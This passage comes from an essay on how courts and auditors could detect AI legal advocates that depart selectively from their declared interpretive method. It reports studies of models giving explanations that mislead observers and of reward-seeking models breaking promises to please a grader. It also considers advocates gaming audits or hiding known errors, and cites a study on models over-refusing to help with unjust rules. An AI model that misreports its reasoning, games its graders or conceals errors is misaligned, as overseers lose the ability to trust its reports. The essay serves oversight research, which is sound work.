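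| Everyone affected had a copy. | Yes, but undeclared | No | Opportunistic departure |
| The administrator had a difficult week. | No | Not tested | Unprincipled departure |

The second reason might arise if a fire were approaching and the administrator ordered people to leave at once. Publication was possible, so the declared exception for impossible cases doesn't apply. The advocate proposes that an order takes effect immediately if waiting would cost lives. To reverse the sides, suppose the order also promised to pay for shelter, and a resident who obeyed now claims the money. The administrator would save money if the order had never taken effect. If the advocate still says the order took effect immediately, and accepts the same rule in later emergencies, the exception is principled and the advocate should add it to the next version of its declaration.

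The third reason is the argument from Case 1. The harbour cases test it better than Case 2, where the two orders reached people in different ways. If every captain had a copy, a rule that copies are enough allows the administrator to fine the captain who sailed, but also requires it to compensate the captain who stayed in port. An advocate that relies on the rule to fine the first captain but rejects it when the second seeks compensation fails the test.

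The judge doesn't have to wait for such a case to arise. The clerk can give the declaration to a fresh instance of the advocate, along with a reversed case in which the opponent relies on the proposed exception. If the instance contests the exception in most of 20 runs, the judge has good evidence that the advocate wouldn't accept it from the other side.

An exception can pass all three tests and still be convenient for the side that proposes it. Suppose the administrator wants the order upheld in 18 of 20 disputes where everyone had a copy. If the administrator's advocate applies the copy rule faithfully, it gains 18 arguments and loses two. The judge should therefore ask how often the exception would help each side, and may reject it as a bad reading of the charter even if the advocate offered it in good faith.

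### What should follow from a finding

How far the court should go depends partly on how likely the finding is to be right. Let p be that probability, B the benefit of acting on a correct finding, and C the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)C, so C must be less than p/(1 − p) times B. In the earlier example with 1,000 advocates, an audit with a 5% false-alarm rate made 80 correct flags and 45 wrong ones, so C could be up to about 1.8 times B. A 1% rate cut the wrong flags to nine and raised that limit to about 8.9 times B. Reading the transcripts and applying the three tests should improve the odds further.

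The mildest response is to tell the judge about the departure and pass on the advocate's explanation. If the finding is wrong, the judge may distrust a sound argument but can still be persuaded by it. In *Young*, the Supreme Court gave no special weight to new official guidance, partly because it contradicted the government's earlier position, but the Court still adopted a reading close to the government's. A weaker judge might treat the departure as proof that the advocate's whole case is bad. To limit this, the judge could write down a provisional view of the merits before hearing about the advocate's record.

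**Discounting or striking the argument.** A judge who discounts an argument gives less weight to what the advocate asks them to take on trust, such as its estimate of its chances of winning. Striking an argument, as under the proposed hearing rules, means disregarding it entirely. If the judge strikes an argument by mistake, the client may lose a case it should have won, and the resulting reading of the charter will bind people who weren't in court.

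Even a correct decision to strike an argument can set a bad precedent, because a forbidden argument may still be right. The judge could ask a neutral adviser whether the argument would have changed the result and, if so, hear it from the adviser. The administrator would then sometimes win with an argument its own advocate had to give up. This weakens the deterrent against departing from the declared method but protects everyone else from a bad precedent.

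**Barring the new position.** Judicial estoppel already lets courts stop a party from contradicting a position that it won with earlier. The leading US case is *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), about the states' boundary in the Piscataqua River. A royal decree of 1740 had put the boundary at the middle of the river. In the 1970s, the states settled a related dispute by agreeing that this meant the middle of the main navigation channel, and the Supreme Court accepted the settlement. New Hampshire later claimed the whole river, arguing that the boundary ran along Maine's shore.

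The Court refused to hear the new claim. It considered whether the two positions were clearly inconsistent, whether a court had accepted the first, and whether the change would give New Hampshire an unfair advantage. It treated these factors as guides rather than a rigid formula, left room for honest mistakes, and recognised that public policy may sometimes justify a change of position.

Estoppel would work well in the harbour cases. Suppose the administrator persuades a court to fine the first captain because handing out copies counts as publication, and then argues that it doesn't count so that it can avoid paying the second captain. The positions contradict each other, a court accepted the first, and the administrator gains from both.

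Estoppel works badly in the original charter cases. It normally applies only to inconsistent positions, and although the advocate changed its method between the cases, a court can accept both arguments without clearly contradicting itself. Estoppel also usually requires that the party won with the first position, and some US courts limit it to statements of fact, which would exclude interpretations of law.

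A court that wrongly bars a position forces the client to defend a reading that may be mistaken, and may keep the mistake in the law. It can often avoid this risk by judging the new reading on its merits. In *Levin*, three justices pointed out that the Court had relied on the government's earlier reading in ruling for it in 1991. The Court then rejected the new reading as "most unnatural", so it didn't need to bar it. For AI advocates, barring a position makes sense mainly when both positions address the same question, the client won with the first, and the advocate's explanation for the change fails the three tests.

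An operator can replace an AI advocate much more easily than a client can replace a human lawyer, by giving another model the same declaration and case file. But if the original advocate was wrongly found to have made an unprincipled departure, replacing it deprives the client of a good advocate, perhaps mid-dispute, and gives opponents more reason to make accusations. Even if the finding is right, a new model with the same instructions to win may behave the same way. The operator should therefore first change the instructions and rerun the disputed cases with the original model. If the departures continue, the operator can replace the model once the current dispute is over. The client's declaration and audit record should carry over to the new model so that the client can't escape a bad record by switching advocates.

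## What a clean audit does not show

An advocate may find it easy to keep to its declared method in every dispute because it picked one that suits its client. A court that penalises selective departures will be tempted to trust such an advocate because it has made none.

### Choosing the method that pays

Suppose the administrator expects 100 disputes over the next two years, under several provisions of the charter, and the interpretive method settles each of them. Textualism favours the administrator in 60% of the disputes and purposivism in 45%. The two methods overlap like this:

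| | Purposivism favours the administrator | Purposivism favours the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Textualism favours the administrator | 25 | 35 |
| Textualism favours the challenger | 20 | 20 |

If an opportunistic advocate can predict that textualism will win it more disputes than purposivism, it can declare textualism and argue from the text in all 100 disputes. It never departs from its declared method, whether the method helps or hurts its case, so a test that compares departure rates in those two situations will never flag it. It still wins 15 more disputes than it would have under purposivism.

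Declaring a method does limit how many disputes the advocate can win. An advocate free to switch methods could win all 80 disputes in which at least one method favours the administrator. One that chose its method by tossing a coin would win 52.5 on average. Free switching therefore gains 27.5 disputes over the coin toss, while a well-chosen declaration gains only 7.5.

Bergeron (2025), in *A Judge's View on Reforming Constitutional Interpretation*, makes the same charge against human judges. Bergeron, who sits on an Ohio appeals court, thinks that some cases have no single right answer, so a judge has to use discretion somewhere. In his view, picking a method that dictates the result is as much a use of discretion as deciding case by case, except that it cuts off honest debate. He adds that ethics rules usually stop candidates for judicial office from saying how they would rule, so some announce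 a method and trust their supporters to infer the rulings. In Wisconsin's 2023 supreme court election, which attracted more than $45 million, the candidates and their backers argued about interpretive methods while cases on abortion and electoral maps were on their way to the court.

Bergeron goes too far in treating a declared textualist as equivalent to a judge who decides case by case, because a fixed choice still binds in later cases. The declared textualist has to lose 40 disputes, including 20 that it could have won by arguing from purpose. A judge who decided case by case would not have to accept those losses.

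But the reply is weaker for a client that can predict its disputes or influence them. Once its advocate has declared textualism, the administrator can publish every order in the register that nobody reads, and its share of favourable disputes will rise above 60%. A declared method also constrains an advocate only on the questions it covers. Law & Liberty's *Scalia Failed to Create a Rule of Law for Precedent* argues that Scalia, although he praised rules, never settled on one for following earlier decisions. He seemed far more hostile to precedents that limited the president's control of the executive branch than to those that expanded federal power.

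Assigning methods at random removes the 7.5-dispute advantage, but real clients may object to it. A less drastic remedy is to have the advocates argue each dispute under several methods. Researchers have proposed simulating panels of interpreters, each with its own method, as a research tool, and an operator could do something similar by running one instance of each side's advocate per method. In 45 of the 100 disputes, textualism and purposivism give the same answer, so the choice between them doesn't matter. In the other 55, the judge learns that the result depends on the method and has to defend a choice. This moves the judgement to another stage instead of removing it, as Coan and Surden argued in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024).

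An auditor who has each dispute argued twice also learns how much the declared method was worth to the client, but not why the client chose it, because a sincere textualist would have declared the same method. A pattern across provisions would be stronger evidence. If the administrator declares a method separately for eight provisions and picks the more profitable of two every time, the odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 256. Even this is inconclusive if textualism favours administrators on every provision, since an honest preference for textualism would then explain all eight choices.

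### Leaning inside the method

An advocate can stay within textualism and still read a word such as "publish" broadly when that helps its client and narrowly when it doesn't. This isn't wrong in itself, because advocates are supposed to argue for their clients. It becomes a problem when a judge treats a clean audit as a reason to believe what the advocate says about the strength of its reading.

Human judges have left themselves a lot of this slack. Bergeron's main example is *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment, ratified in 1791, protects an individual right to bear arms. Scalia's majority opinion starts with the text and its original meaning, then surveys state constitutions from 1789 to 1820 and debates and commentary from after the Civil War. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that statements made so long afterwards could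 not reveal what the framers intended. Bergeron calls it the kitchen sink problem when a judge who wants to persuade colleagues cites every source that might help. He also cites a survey of 42 federal appeals judges, none of whom would accept the label "textualist" without qualification.

A closed list of sources would have excluded the later material in *Heller*, but it would not have settled every dispute about what the earlier material meant. Statutes raise the same difficulty because opposing canons of interpretation can support different readings. Purushothama and colleagues found that rewording a question often changed a model's reading, so an AI advocate that consults other models has further room to choose among readings.

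An advocate's estimates in reversed pairs can reveal a lean. The average overstatement is half the amount by which the sum of the two estimates exceeds 100%, so the advocate that gave 60% and 90% overstated its readings by an average of 25 points.

However, this test can mistake an advocate's skill for slack in the charter. In Suttle and Lillis's trial, stronger advocates won more than half the time on randomly assigned sides, so one facing a weak opponent might honestly and correctly predict a 70% chance of winning in both versions. Its estimates would add up to 140%, and the judge would learn more from them about the advocate than about the charter. The auditor should therefore ask the advocate to estimate the chance that a neutral reader would accept the reading without hearing any argument, and check that estimate against the answers of actual neutral readers.

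The court could also extend judicial estoppel to every reading the advocate has argued, whether or not that reading won. The advocate would lose most of its freedom to choose how to read the word "publish", but it would have a reason to choose its early disputes carefully.

### Reasons that don't predict the next argument

A coder records the reasons an advocate wrote down, which may not be the reasons it argued as it did. The advocate's instructions determine its conclusion, so the declared method shouldn't be expected to explain that. But the method should determine which sources the advocate relies on and how it rates the strength of its case. If something else determines these, a clean audit does not reliably predict how the advocate will argue in the next dispute.

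Researchers usually test a model's explanations by altering the case and checking whether the explanation helps an observer predict the new answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

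(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

or the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. Observers who improve from 75% to 82% score 28%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried some information. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. An auditor who read only the first answer would have recorded a principled argument.

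Scores also varied by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas. Contested legal readings are probably more like the dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues leave open how well their results apply to models that have an incentive to misreport their reasoning, as an advocate with a client does.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both people and model judges predict a model's answers to altered questions. The gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker model judge and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted well without explanations. The models they studied are old, and the gains depended on how they altered the questions.

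The label a model puts on its reasoning may be too broad to reveal much. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), 92% to 100% of the models' initial rationales fell into one category, expected value. Altering those cases flipped the decision in the predicted direction 59% of the time for o3, 73% for Sonnet 4.6, 74% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Opus 4.8, though these estimates are too uncertain to rank the models. Some factors that strongly affected decisions never appeared in the explanations.

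*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) provides the closest legal evidence. The researchers kept the facts of a case fixed and replaced the legal authority the model had to apply. For instance, they asked whether a state had violated the right to private life, then whether it had violated the ban on torture on the same facts. Seven open models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed in 30% to 77% of the human rights and US Supreme Court cases.

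Some of the unchanged verdicts were legitimate, because the same facts can violate both provisions or neither. A cleaner comparison used confidentiality agreements and only the 12 cases per model in which the two correct answers differed. A model that answered correctly would have changed its verdict every time, but the models did so only 50% to 67% of the time. The samples are small, and the models had at most 70 billion parameters, so current advocates may do much better. The result still undermines the assumption that an argument that cites the right provision depends on it.

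An auditor could test the charter advocate by editing the court's dictionary so that "publish" expressly includes handing out copies. The advocate's estimate of its chances in Case 1 should then rise sharply. If it stays at 20%, the estimate probably didn't depend much on the dictionary.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) shows that such tests need a control. When a model said it had rejected an option because the description lacked some fact, Rastogi added the fact and asked again. In one run with three small models, this changed the choice more often than adding an unrelated sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The same comparison was not statistically significant with three other models, or when there were more options. The most robust finding was that an unrelated sentence had more effect when added to the option the model had criticised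 than to one it had ignored. The auditor should therefore also edit an irrelevant dictionary entry and check whether the estimate changes.

Testing this way is affordable. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for what causes a model's odd behaviour, at about $1 to $2 per investigation of 5 to 15 experiments. In one investigation, the model Gemma 3 gave the wrong return value for a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two parameters in the code reduced the errors to one in 30.

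Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another model predict the effect of an edit. Training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour did help, and the improvement carried over to new settings. Training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results, and confident but often wrong details misled stronger observers. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. Mayne and colleagues, using a different test, found that a model's own explanations were slightly more informative than an outsider's. Either way, the auditor loses little by asking an outside model that has studied the advocate's record.

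An auditor could apply Mayne and colleagues' score to the declaration itself. Before each dispute, the advocate privately says which side its method favours, and an observer predicts that answer. If the observer is right 60% of the time without the declaration and 90% with it, the score is 75%. If the observer then learns who the client is and improves to 96%, the client's interest is affecting an answer that should depend only on the method. The auditor would learn this even if the advocate had never publicly departed from its declaration.

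### Training against the audit

An operator that wants its advocate to pass will be tempted to train it on audit results. That training rewards arguments that coders record as faithful, which are only roughly the same as arguments that follow the declared method. As long as the coders' records match the method, an advocate that has learned to get coders' approval will write the same arguments as one that follows its declaration.

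Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, faced the same problem with graders, the automated processes that score a model's output during training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

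| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test whose grader rewarded honesty would have made the late version look more honest than the earlier one. In a separate experiment on coding style, training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

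Højmark and colleagues instilled these beliefs through training because a model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did this in one of their examples and sided with the users. But the training had a side effect in the earlier version of o3, where both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its original rate, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The experiments also used coding tasks and an older model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current legal advocate would behave.

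The same design could still work for advocates. One copy of the advocate would learn that auditors prefer arguments that open with the dictionary and that the court prefers arguments that open with the rest of the charter. A second copy would learn the opposite. If each copy opens its arguments the way it learned that auditors prefer, the advocate is writing for the audit. The test requires the operator's cooperation, since nobody else can retrain the model. Such a result would show only that the advocate responds to auditors' preferences, not that it would mislead them about something important.

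Keeping some disputes and coders out of training is simpler, but it fails if the operator can retry. If an audit catches a selective advocate 80% of the time and an operator submits ten selective versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The operator should have to name one version before the audit, and any later version should be tested on new disputes. The supply of suitable disputes limits how often an auditor can retest.

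### Consistent and wrong

Suppose the administrator's advocate passes all of these tests and does follow textualism. In Case 2 it still argues that people must obey an order published in a register that nobody reads. If the charter's makers wanted people to know which orders bind them, textualism is the wrong method for this sentence, and the advocate will repeat the mistake in every dispute.

The argument over neutral principles shows that two consistent readers can disagree widely. According to the Encyclopedia of the American Constitution's *Neutral Principles*, Wechsler personally favoured the 1954 decision against school segregation. But he saw it as a case about freedom of association, and could find no neutral way to choose between denying association to people who wanted it and imposing it on people who didn't. The legal scholar Robert Bork (1971) also wanted principles that apply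 to all cases. He reasoned that the constitutional guarantee of equality was meant at least to protect Black people from government discrimination, so the Court had to choose a general principle of equality and apply it throughout. An auditor could pass both men for consistency without knowing whose principle was right.

Scalia argued that even a bad rule is sometimes better than none, because people need to know what the law requires. This is a fair defence of a predictable method when the people affected can find out what results it produces. Predictability helps the administrator and anyone whose lawyer checks the register, but it does little for someone fined under an order they had never heard of.

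An auditor can partly check correctness by trying the declared method on disputes where competent readers agree about the answer, whatever method they use. If textualism often gives an answer that almost nobody accepts, it probably doesn't suit the provision. Competent readers disagree about hard disputes, and if Bergeron is right, some of these have no correct answer. In hard disputes, consistency may be the most an auditor can check.

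Pressure to be consistent can also stop an advocate from correcting an error. An advocate might discover, a year after declaring its method, that the court's dictionary misdescribes how people used "publish" when they adopted the charter. If it says so and argues from the better evidence, a coder will record a departure, so an advocate that loses reward for every departure has a reason to keep quiet about the error.

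Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, report a similar rigidity in language models asked to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75% of the time, and in most cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve to be followed but declined anyway. An advocate trained heavily on consistency could likewise recognise a flaw in its method and carry on, although revising a method is different from getting around a rule.

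The court could let advocates report errors without penalty, in a log separate from their arguments. Each report should state the correction as a general rule and list the earlier disputes it would have changed, including those the client won. The auditor can then check which side the corrections help. If each correction were equally likely to help either side, at least nine out of ten would favour the administrator only about 1% of the time.

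An advocate will still tend to look for errors in its declared method when it is losing a dispute. A fresh instance that doesn't know the client could review the method every few months, which would make the search more even. Corrections would apply to later disputes, but people who had already lost under the mistaken reading would get no help unless the court reopened their cases.
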